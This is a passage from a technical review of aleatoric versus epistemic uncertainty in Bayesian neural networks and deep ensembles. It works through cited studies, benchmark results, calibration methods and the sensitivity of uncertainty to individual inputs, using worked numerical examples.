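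A simulation with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over smooth functions, showed the same effect on a small scale. Two candidate explanations agreed everywhere in the training range but differed outside it. As the training set grew from 2 to 32 points, the epistemic term just outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Young accepts that nobody means the definition so literally, and that "reducible" means reducible by some data, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data we are allowed to collect, which is the point of the three categories. If we allow any data at all, the definition adds nothing to the mutual information. Young mainly objects to how people use the definition. Active-learning systems often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same distribution, and researchers validate estimators by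 showing that the epistemic term shrinks as the dataset grows. An estimator that correctly stayed at 1 bit in the hidden-bit problem would fail that validation.

A shrinking epistemic term shows that the data can at least partly settle the question. Young turns this into a statistical test. In simulations, it detected a decline in all ten runs where the data could distinguish the candidate explanations, and in none of the ten where they could not. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the data can't settle the question, since a slow decline also looks flat. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic term, which is available when the experimenter knows the prior that generated the data but usually not for a trained network.

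Before the proof, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that reducibility depends heavily on what we define as knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) give the example of using a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high, but adding the location would explain much of the variation.

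### How bias gets into the noise estimate

So far, only the interpretation of the two terms has been in doubt. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that the estimates themselves are also biased, because errors in the mean prediction make the aleatoric term too large and are left out of the epistemic term.

A network that outputs both a mean $\hat{f}(x)$ and a variance learns to match the variance to the average squared error around that mean. If the true mean is $f(x)$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$, that average is

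$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat{f}(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\big)^2$$

The loss does not separate the two terms on the right. If the noise variance is 0.5 and the mean prediction is off by 1, the network learns a variance of 1.5, two thirds of which is error that a better model would remove. The epistemic term would reflect this error only if the sampled networks' predictions differed. The formula also treats $\hat{f}$ as fixed, but a network that has fitted the noise in its training examples has training errors that are too small, so it learns too low a variance.

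Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman illustrate the problem with one-dimensional data:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, x^4)$$

Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations with almost no noise. To the right of 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise variance rises to 1. An ideal method would therefore give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members all made similar errors there and so disagreed little, which gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left.

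To find out how much the predictions really vary, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks with different random initialisations on each. The variance across these 200 networks serves as a reference. They also measured the average bias, meaning how far the mean prediction was from the true curve after averaging over datasets:

| Method | Epistemic variance (100 examples) | Bias (100) | Epistemic variance (500 examples) | Bias (500) |
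|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

For the deep ensemble with 100 examples, the square root of the epistemic variance is about 0.08, a little over half the bias. Dropout gives a similar result.

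The other methods fit the argument less well. In Jiménez and colleagues' table, variational inference, HMC and Laplace all overestimate the reference variance with 100 examples, HMC by a factor of about 50, although the paper states that every method tested underestimated it. They attribute the high values of the richer posteriors to a failure to learn the function at all. That may be right, since HMC's noise estimate was also off by 7.9 on average, against 0.24 for the deep ensemble. Still, their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is safer for ensembles and dropout than for these methods.

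If the true function were a draw from the prior and the posterior were exact, the epistemic variance would account for bias, because it would equal the expected squared error of the mean prediction. A shortfall therefore indicates a bad prior or a bad approximation to the posterior. This result is of little use for large networks, where the prior is usually an arbitrary Gaussian on the weights and every practical method approximates the posterior.

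Researchers also disagree about whether bias should count as epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues say it should, because more data or a better model would reduce it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* treats it as a separate check against reality, because calculating it requires the true distribution, while the other terms need only the model. It also describes a later benchmark by Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), who kept the inputs of real datasets but generated the targets from a Gaussian process so they could compute each term's correct value. Existing estimators again followed the variance and responded only weakly to bias. A low epistemic term cannot rule out an error that all the networks share, however bias is classified.

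### When weights and latent noise explain the same data

A BNN with latent variables can confuse its two kinds of uncertainty even when its mean prediction is accurate. In the two-weight model with its noise written as $x_2 z / \sqrt{2}$, increase $w_2$ by any amount $\delta$ and reduce the latent value $z_n$ of every training example by $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$:

$$(w_2 + \delta)\,x_2 + \frac{x_2\,(z_n - \sqrt{2}\,\delta)}{\sqrt{2}} = w_2 x_2 + \frac{x_2 z_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

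Every training output stays the same, so both explanations have the same likelihood. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that different parameter settings fit the data equally well. Only the prior on $z$ limits the exchange, by making it improbable that the $z_n$ all shift in the same direction.

An exact posterior accounts for this by averaging over all possible values of the $z_n$, but an approximate one may not. Suppose we have 50 training examples at $x = (0, 1)$, a flat prior on $w_2$, and a small constant noise of variance 0.01 in addition to the latent noise of variance 0.5. The exact posterior variance of $w_2$ is $0.51/50 \approx 0.01$. Mean-field inference treats $w_2$ and the $z_n$ as independent, so it gives $w_2$ the variance it would have if we knew every $z_n$, which is $0.01/50 = 0.0002$, about 50 times too small. The total predictive variance at that input changes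 only from 0.52 to 0.51, so checking the predictions against test data would hardly reveal the mistake. Depeweg and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the epistemic term vanishing as they moved towards ordinary variational inference.

Searching for the single most probable combination of weights and latent values can be worse. For example, suppose the data are pure noise, $y_n = s z_n$, with standard Gaussian priors on $s$ and on each $z_n$. A larger $s$ is itself less probable, but it allows every $z_n$ to be smaller and therefore more probable. The joint probability is highest when $s^4 = \sum_n y_n^2$. If the true standard deviation of the noise is 1, then 10,000 observations give an $s$ of about 10, and the estimate gets worse as the data grow. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) found this kind of bias in latent-variable BNNs generally. The most probable weights and latent values can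 differ from the true ones even with unlimited data.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids both mistakes if it runs for long enough, because it samples the weights and latent values jointly. Depeweg and colleagues found that one of their fits matched a long HMC run, which is encouraging but validates only the approximation. What counts as noise in the posterior still depends on the prior for $z$, and if that prior is wrong, HMC will reproduce the wrong split.

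### What disagreement in an ensemble depends on

Deep ensembles have no latent variables, but the source of their disagreement is also unclear. If we could repeat the whole process of collecting data $\mathcal{D}$ and training with random choices $\gamma$, the variance of the prediction would be

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D},\gamma}(\hat{y}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat{y} \mid \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{training procedure}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat{y} \mid \mathcal{D}]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

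The random choices include the initial weights and the order of the examples. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the procedural term. Bootstrap ensembles, which train each member on a resampled version of the dataset, should also capture some of the data term, but still fell short of the reference in Jiménez and colleagues' experiments.

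Jain and Bates (2025) separated the same two components and found that training randomness made up most of the epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that a deep ensemble misses only the smaller component. But two theorems by Young suggest that training randomness can have little to do with ignorance, so capturing the larger component may not be an advantage.

One theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise. Many weight settings then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. It never changes the combinations of weights that the data say nothing about, so these keep their random initial values. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at $x$ is

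$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the exact posterior variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. In the example with two equal inputs, the exact variance at $(1, -1)$ is 2 when $\tau = 1$. An ensemble that starts from weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 reports 0.02. Simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

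Young takes this to mean that ensemble disagreement is just initialisation noise, but that goes too far for the linear model. Both formulas contain $\lVert P x \rVert^2$, so the ensemble ranks all inputs in the same order as the exact posterior, even though it gets the scale wrong. The error in scale would matter for an error bar, or for deciding how much of the total uncertainty is epistemic, but not for a task that needs only a ranking, such as flagging the 1% of inputs with the highest uncertainty.

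The other theorem covers predictors that train on many datasets and then receive a new dataset as part of their input. In the hidden-bit problem, $J$ is 1 in half of these datasets and 0 in the other half, and the coin flips never show which. The prediction with the lowest average log-loss is therefore 50/50. Every well-trained member converges to it, so the members stop disagreeing. Samples from the true posterior would disagree, with half confident in one label and half in the other.

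Young tested this on the version with 10% noise, where the true epistemic term is 0.368 nats. The estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 after very brief training to 0.00035 after training 3,000 times as long. The fully trained ensemble predicts 50/50, which is the best possible forecast, and passes every calibration test, but its estimate counts nearly all the epistemic uncertainty as noise. The theorem does not apply to an ordinary deep ensemble trained once on one dataset, though disagreement can also shrink in large models of that kind for other reasons.

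Practical ensembles lie between these two cases. Heiss and colleagues note that batch size, learning rate, weight decay and initialisation affect how much the members disagree, and that people usually choose these settings without considering disagreement. So when training randomness accounts for most of an epistemic estimate, a different learning rate could change the estimate even if the data stayed the same.

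### Correlation between the two estimated terms

If the two terms measured different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) checked this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compared 19 uncertainty methods on 13 tasks, although one method was too unstable to run on ImageNet.

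Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy split applies to them. For each one, the benchmark measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms, which is 1 if both terms rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. An alternative decomposition gave similar results, and artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not lower the correlations much.

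Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a network has had fewer chances to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by correlating the models' epistemic terms with disagreement among human annotators, which they used as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45. Random errors in the models' epistemic estimates could make this figure too low, but they would have to be large to explain a correlation of 0.9.

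The shape of the entropy function probably contributes as well. A classifier turns scores into probabilities, and the same difference in scores has much less effect on the probabilities when the network is confident. Suppose two networks always differ by 1 in their log-odds for one of two classes:

| Log-odds in the two networks | Probabilities | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
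| −0.5, 0.5 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.044 |
| 3.5, 4.5 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The networks' scores have the same spread in both rows, but the epistemic term is about 14 times smaller in the second row, where the aleatoric term is also small. So if the spread varies little from image to image, the two terms will rise and fall together.

The benchmark also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of a single ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input is from Gaussians fitted to each class in the network's internal features. Almost all the other methods had a correlation with annotator disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46, but the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to it. The low correlation between the two scores is not just a result of noise, because the Mahalanobis score was the best detector of unfamiliar images and the ordinary network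 predicted annotator disagreement about as well as the other methods. The high correlations between the two parts therefore come mostly from the decompositions and not from the images.

The test of unfamiliar images mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with an equal number of corrupted versions, such as blurred or noisy ones. The corruption, a form of covariate shift, was mild but reduced classification accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis score had an advantage because it was the only method tuned on these corruptions at this severity. Its lead disappeared one severity level higher. Another method based on distances in feature space had the lowest AUROC, 0.675.

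Disagreement was often not the best score for identifying unfamiliar inputs, although in theory the epistemic term should identify them. For each method that produces a distribution, the benchmark included up to 14 ways of turning the distribution into a single number. The best of these methods was a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of the network. Its performance fell to that of a single ordinary network when its scores were restricted to the terms from the entropy split.

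Both datasets involve image classification with plenty of training data, and the results may differ where data are scarce and epistemic uncertainty is larger. Even between these two datasets, the methods ranked very differently on nine of the 13 tasks. The high correlation between the terms was one of the findings that held on both.

### Whether to keep the distinction

Estimation failure fits the evidence on bias, latent variables and initialisation, but it does not explain the hidden-bit problem, where the posterior is exact and the definition still fails. If all of these problems were failures of estimation, better posteriors and priors would eventually fix them, and the distinction itself would be sound. Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend this position in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to *Subjective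 Risk Decomposition*, they attribute the difficulties to the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) object to the entropy measures themselves. They propose axioms that any measure of uncertainty should satisfy, and show that entropy and mutual information violate several of them. For example, with two classes, a uniform distribution over all possible class probabilities should represent complete ignorance and therefore have the maximum epistemic uncertainty. However, its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a posterior split evenly between two networks that are each certain of a different class. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases.

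Which posterior should have the higher epistemic uncertainty depends on what we mean by the term. If we mean the range of possibilities we cannot exclude, it should be the uniform distribution, because the contradictory pair excludes everything except two extremes. The pair should be higher if we mean how much we would learn from an observation, since one label would be enough to identify the correct network. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, argue that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other, and they prefer a spectrum of uncertainties suited to different tasks. Switching from entropy to variance would not settle this case, because the epistemic variance is also higher for the contradictory pair (0.25, against 0.083).

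Another axiom requires uncertainty to increase when the posterior spreads out. Total entropy violates it because it depends only on the average prediction. If the networks' predictions move apart while their average stays the same, the epistemic term rises and the aleatoric term falls by the same amount. This is a problem if the aleatoric term is meant to measure noise in the world, which does not decrease when we become less certain about it. It makes more sense to read the term as the average noise the networks predict, which can fall as the posterior spreads out.

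*Subjective Risk Decomposition* argues that such axioms are requirements on the loss function, because the choice of loss determines both terms. The user then has to decide which loss matters, and for a medical diagnosis that depends on the consequences of mistakes.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms cannot represent everything researchers want to know, which includes how uncertain a model is, how that would change with more data, how accurate the model is, and how much the outcomes vary. As a result, different papers use the same words for different quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead start from a decision and its loss. They define a model's uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. The epistemic part is the expected reduction in that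 loss after collecting specified data and updating the model. They treat accuracy separately, as something to check against outside data.

Specifying in advance which data we will collect also solves the hidden-bit problem. The epistemic part is zero if we plan to collect more examples at $x = 0$, and it is all of the uncertainty if we plan to collect one at $x = 1$. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that the usual entropy-based terms can be useful for choosing data even when they are poor estimates of what they are said to measure. The active-learning experiments by Depeweg and colleagues are consistent with this.

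There is also practical evidence that separating the terms is worthwhile. Calibration means adjusting a model's probabilities so that they match how often it is right. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant, so it has to make every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. Heiss and colleagues use two constants. If $f_m(x)$ are the scores from network $m$ and $\bar{f}(x)$ is their average over the $M$ networks, the adjusted prediction is

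$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar{f}(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)}{c_1}\right)$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. A larger $c_1$ makes each network less certain, which mainly affects the aleatoric term, and a larger $c_2$ moves the networks further apart. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, two networks with log-odds of 1 and 3 move to 0 and 4, while two networks that both have log-odds of 2 stay where they are. The method chooses the constants that give the best log-loss on validation data.

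Heiss and colleagues designed this method for ensembles that overestimate noise and underestimate disagreement, which they say is the usual result of too much regularisation. Jiménez and colleagues found errors in the same direction. On text classification tasks, the two constants reduced the log-loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. They also reduced the number of classes needed for a prediction to contain the right one with a given probability by up to 20%. An ensemble of five networks calibrated this way could outperform one of 50 with ordinary temperature scaling.

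These gains suggest that disagreement between the networks carries information beyond their average confidence. They do not show that the adjusted terms equal the true noise and ignorance, because the method optimises only the combined prediction. If all the networks make the same mistake at some input, $f_m(x) - \bar{f}(x)$ is zero there, and no value of $c_2$ will reveal the mistake.

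## How uncertainty changes when one input changes

The aleatoric and epistemic terms each describe the uncertainty for all the inputs together. They may show that a prediction for a patient is uncertain, but not whether the patient's age or blood pressure contributes to that uncertainty. The simplest way to find out is to change one input slightly and see how much the uncertainty changes. The uncertainty slope is the derivative of an uncertainty term with respect to one input.

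### From prediction slopes to uncertainty slopes

People have long used derivatives to inspect ordinary neural networks. For a trained network $f$ and $N$ test points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the usual measure of sensitivity to input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If $S_i$ is near zero, small changes in input $i$ hardly affect the predictions at the test points.

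In their 2017 paper on sensitivity analysis, Depeweg and colleagues apply the same formula to the two parts of the predictive uncertainty. They use standard deviations instead of variances:

$$\sigma_e(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}, \qquad \sigma_a(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, w]\big]}$$

They then differentiate each one with respect to each input and average over the test points:

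$$S_i^{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_e(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad S_i^{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_a(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The two standard deviations come from the nested sampling described earlier, which uses many latent values for each draw of the weights. Once the draws are fixed, each estimate is an ordinary function of $x$ that software can differentiate.

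Writing $m(w)$ for the mean output of the network with weights $w$, the epistemic slope is

$$\frac{\partial \sigma_e}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma_e}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\!\left(m(w),\ \frac{\partial m(w)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sensitivity of predictive uncertainty to $x_i$ is positive when the highest of the networks' predictions also rise fastest as $x_i$ increases, because the predictions then move apart. It is negative when the predictions converge.

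In the two-weight model at $(1, 2)$, the epistemic standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25x_1^2 + 0.01x_2^2} = 0.54$. Its slopes are $0.25 \cdot 1/0.54 = 0.46$ for $x_1$ and $0.01 \cdot 2/0.54 = 0.04$ for $x_2$. The aleatoric standard deviation is $|x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, which does not depend on $x_1$:

| Slope at $(1, 2)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 2 | −1 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.04 |
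| Aleatoric standard deviation | 0 | 0.71 |

Increasing $x_1$ makes the networks disagree more, and increasing $x_2$ mostly adds noise. The slopes of the mean prediction show neither effect.

### Experiments on artificial and real data

Depeweg and colleagues first tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer, at least roughly. They generated 500 points from

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\left|\cos(x_2/2)\right|\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

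Here $x_1$ determines the shape of the curve and $x_2$ affects only the noise. The values of $x_2$ are uniform between −4 and 4, while $x_1$ follows an exponential distribution that starts at −4, so the data become sparser as $x_1$ increases. On average, only about 68 of the 500 points have a positive $x_1$. The model was a latent-variable BNN with two hidden layers. The results use 200 × 200 samples per test point and are averaged over five repetitions of the experiment.

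As expected, the epistemic slope came mainly from $x_1$ and the aleatoric slope from $x_2$. The aleatoric result is more convincing because the true slopes are known exactly. The true noise level does not change with $x_1$, and the absolute value of its slope with respect to $x_2$ averages 1.06 over the sampled range. The epistemic slope has no comparable true value, since it depends on the prior and the approximation to the posterior as well as on the data.

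They then applied the method to eight standard regression datasets, most of them from the UCI repository, a public collection:

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Larger slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 9 | Aleatoric |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 11 | Aleatoric |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | Epistemic |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | Epistemic |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | Mixed |
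| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 16 | Mixed |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 8,192 | 8 | Mixed |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | 8 | Mixed |

Depeweg and colleagues attribute the pattern to dataset size and probably also to how varied the data are. Size could explain the contrast between the protein structure and Boston housing datasets. It explains less about the wine and concrete datasets, which are similar in size but have opposite results.

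Network size also affects both uncertainty terms. A network that is too small tends to raise the aleatoric term, because structure it cannot fit is counted as noise, while one that is too large tends to raise the epistemic term. To limit these effects, networks with 20, 40, 60 and 80 units per layer were compared by the log-likelihood of test data. On the concrete dataset, all four sizes scored between −3.02 and −2.99. Scores this close are little help in judging which network correctly divides the uncertainty between the two terms.

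In the power-plant data, the target is the hourly electrical output of a plant with gas and steam turbines. Temperature and ambient pressure had the highest aleatoric slopes. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that both affect combustion in complex ways that the four inputs only partly describe. They recommend treating a high aleatoric slope as a sign that the input interacts with something unmeasured, and looking for new measurements that might explain the noise.

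This is a sensible place to start looking, but the slope cannot show that a useful measurement exists. In a latent-variable model, all noise beyond a constant level comes from an unobserved input, so noise that varies with temperature will always look like an interaction between temperature and that input. The cause could equally be a sensor that becomes less accurate in hot weather. It could also be error in the mean prediction, which Jiménez and colleagues showed ends up in the noise estimate.

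### Inputs that are constant in the training data

The task in the naval data is to predict how far the compressor of a ship's gas turbine has decayed. Two of the 16 inputs, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, are constant across all examples. Both had high epistemic slopes but little effect on the mean prediction. According to Depeweg and colleagues, the model has learned that these inputs have no influence, but any change from their constant values would make its predictions highly uncertain.

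We can check this by adding a third input, $x_3$, with weight $w_3$, to the two-weight model. Standardising an input means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so an input that never varies becomes 0 in every example (there is no spread to divide by). The product $w_3 x_3$ is then always zero, and the likelihood does not depend on $w_3$:

$$p(w_3 \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_1, w_2)\, p(w_3) \propto p(w_3)$$

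The posterior for $w_3$ is therefore the same as its prior. Depeweg used a prior variance of 1, so $w_3 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ however many examples we collect. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove the same for first-layer weights in networks with hidden layers, if each such weight is independent of the others under the prior.

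The contribution of $x_3$ to the mean prediction is $\mathbb{E}[w_3]\,x_3 = 0$, which has slope 0. Its contribution to the epistemic standard deviation is $|x_3|$, which has slope 1 in either direction away from zero. This agrees with Depeweg and colleagues' explanation.

However, their slopes are derivatives at the test points, where $x_3$ is also 0. The other two weights contribute 0.29 to the epistemic variance at $(1, 2)$, so with all three inputs

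$$\sigma_e = \sqrt{0.29 + x_3^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma_e}{\partial x_3} = \frac{x_3}{\sqrt{0.29 + x_3^2}}$$

| $x_3$ | Epistemic standard deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.99 |

The slope of the model's uncertainty with respect to $x_3$ is exactly zero at $x_3 = 0$, its only value in the dataset. This also holds for networks with hidden layers. Because the prior is symmetric around zero, the model is equally uncertain at $x_3 = 0.1$ and $x_3 = -0.1$, and a smooth curve that is symmetric around zero has zero slope there.

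With an exact posterior and unlimited samples, the two naval inputs would therefore have had epistemic slopes of zero. One likely reason they did not is sampling error. Among 200 draws of the weights, $w_3$ will correlate slightly with the rest of the prediction by chance. In the three-weight model, this alone gives an average absolute slope of about 0.06, which is more than the true slope of 0.04 for $x_2$. Averaging over more test points does not remove this error, because absolute values cannot cancel. The error is also proportional to the spread of the input's weight, so inputs whose weights are still at the prior will tend to have larger estimated slopes. Another possible reason is that the approximate posterior for these weights was not centred exactly on zero. Depeweg started the weight means at small random values, and the likelihood would not have corrected them.

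Sampling error would affect the slope of the mean prediction about as much as the slope of the epistemic uncertainty. But in Depeweg and colleagues' chart for the naval data, the axis for the mean runs to 20 and the epistemic axis only to 0.4, so a bar of the same value could look tall on the epistemic axis and be invisible on the mean axis.

Their conclusion about the turbine still holds. Moving $x_3$ from 0 to 1 more than doubles the epistemic standard deviation, from 0.54 to 1.14. To detect this increase reliably, we need to recompute the uncertainty a step away from the training value instead of differentiating at the training value.

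With hidden layers, the mean prediction also changes when $x_3$ moves away from zero. Consider a ReLU unit whose other inputs add up to 1. Its average output over the random $w_3$ is 1 at $x_3 = 0$, 1.08 at $x_3 = 1$ and 1.76 at $x_3 = 3$, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged. An input the model has learned nothing about can therefore bias its predictions as well as make them uncertain.

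Izmailov and colleagues found that a 20-layer BNN sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 44% accurate on strongly pixelated photographs, against 69% for an ordinarily trained network, although the BNN was over five percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs. They trace much of this loss of accuracy to combinations of inputs that are constant in the training data, because training leaves the weights for these combinations at their prior distribution. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the sampled weights for nearly constant combinations of pixels matched the prior almost exactly. Adding noise to those combinations reduced the BNN's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network.

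The ordinary network is robust because weight decay pushes weights that have no effect on its training predictions towards zero. The same happens in each member of a deep ensemble, so $x_3$ has no effect on the members' predictions, which stay close together however far it moves. An engineer who computed slopes from a deep ensemble would conclude that the compressor's air temperature needs no attention. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members' predictions would diverge as $x_3$ moved.

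Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made their BNNs more accurate on most kinds of corrupted images. It would also weaken the warning that epistemic uncertainty gives when $x_3$ changes, since a prior variance of 0.0001 for $w_3$ reduces that weight's contribution to the epistemic standard deviation from $|x_3|$ to $0.01|x_3|$. Such a prior is appropriate if changes in $x_3$ are irrelevant, but the training data cannot show whether they are.

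### Whether a high epistemic slope means an input needs monitoring

Depeweg and colleagues recommend carefully monitoring inputs with a high epistemic slope, or adding safety mechanisms, to keep their values in regions where the model is confident. In the naval data, however, the inputs that most need monitoring can have a true slope of zero. A slope also measures how quickly uncertainty changes, while an operator usually wants to know how high it is as well.

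The level of uncertainty and its slope can be very different. In the artificial dataset, the standard deviation of the noise is highest at $x_2 = 0$, where it equals 3 and its slope is 0. At $x_2 = 3$ the standard deviation is only 0.21, but its slope has nearly its largest absolute value, 1.50. Epistemic uncertainty may also peak, and so have a slope of zero, in the middle of a gap between two clusters of data.

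Uncertainty can also level off. Suppose we model a curve with a Gaussian process that has a prior standard deviation of 1, a length scale of 1 and one noise-free observation at $x = 0$. The epistemic standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1 - e^{-x^2}}$. At $x = 0.5$ it is 0.47, with a slope of 0.83. At $x = 3$ it is almost 1, the highest possible value, but the slope is only 0.0004. Someone who monitored only the slope would see a problem near the observation but miss the greater uncertainty far from it.

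Averaging the absolute slopes over test points discards their signs. In the two-weight model, the epistemic slope for $x_1$ is 0.46 at $(1, 2)$ and −0.46 at $(-1, 2)$. Increasing $x_1$ raises epistemic uncertainty at the first point and lowers it at the second, but both points contribute equally to the average. The average also doesn't show where the changes happen. A slope of 5 at one test point in 100 and zero at the rest gives the same average as a slope of 0.05 everywhere.

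These problems are easy to reduce by reporting signed slopes at individual inputs, together with the uncertainty itself. Moving one input at a time causes a problem that is harder to fix, as Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge. Recall the model in which two inputs always had equal values during training, so that the data determined $a + b$ but not $a - b$. With posterior variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.99, the epistemic standard deviation is

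$$\sigma_e = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.98\,x_1 x_2}$$

At $(1, 1)$ the predictive uncertainty is 0.14, and its slope with respect to each input is 0.07. If both inputs increase to 2, the uncertainty rises to 0.28, as the slopes predict. If only $x_1$ increases to 2, the slope predicts 0.21, but the actual value is 1.02. The two slopes cancel when one input increases and the other decreases by the same amount, so they don't reflect the uncertainty in the one direction where the model has almost no information.

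Images have many such dependencies because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Chai (2018) computed uncertainty slopes for photographs from CIFAR-10 and found that neighbouring pixels often had quite different slopes. The method also produced a separate map for each colour channel, although a person sees the three channels as a single colour. Chai concludes that the method works well when inputs can vary independently, but for images prefers hiding a whole patch and measuring how the uncertainty changes.

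Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* that the gradients of uncertainty with respect to the input can be noisy and tend to vanish when the uncertainty is small, which leaves scattered maps that are hard to interpret. Their method instead assigns each pixel a share of the total uncertainty.

Slopes also depend on units. At $(1, 2)$, the epistemic slope for $x_1$ is about 12 times the slope for $x_2$. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, their slopes per standard deviation are 0.05 and 0.37, so $x_2$ has the larger one. Standardised slopes are usually easier to compare, but using them assumes that the relevant change in an input is a typical change in the training data. This assumption makes no sense for a constant input, which has no typical change. If the software doesn't rescale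 the naval temperature, measuring it in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would make the same physical change numerically 1.8 times as large, and the prior would assign it 1.8 times the epistemic standard deviation.

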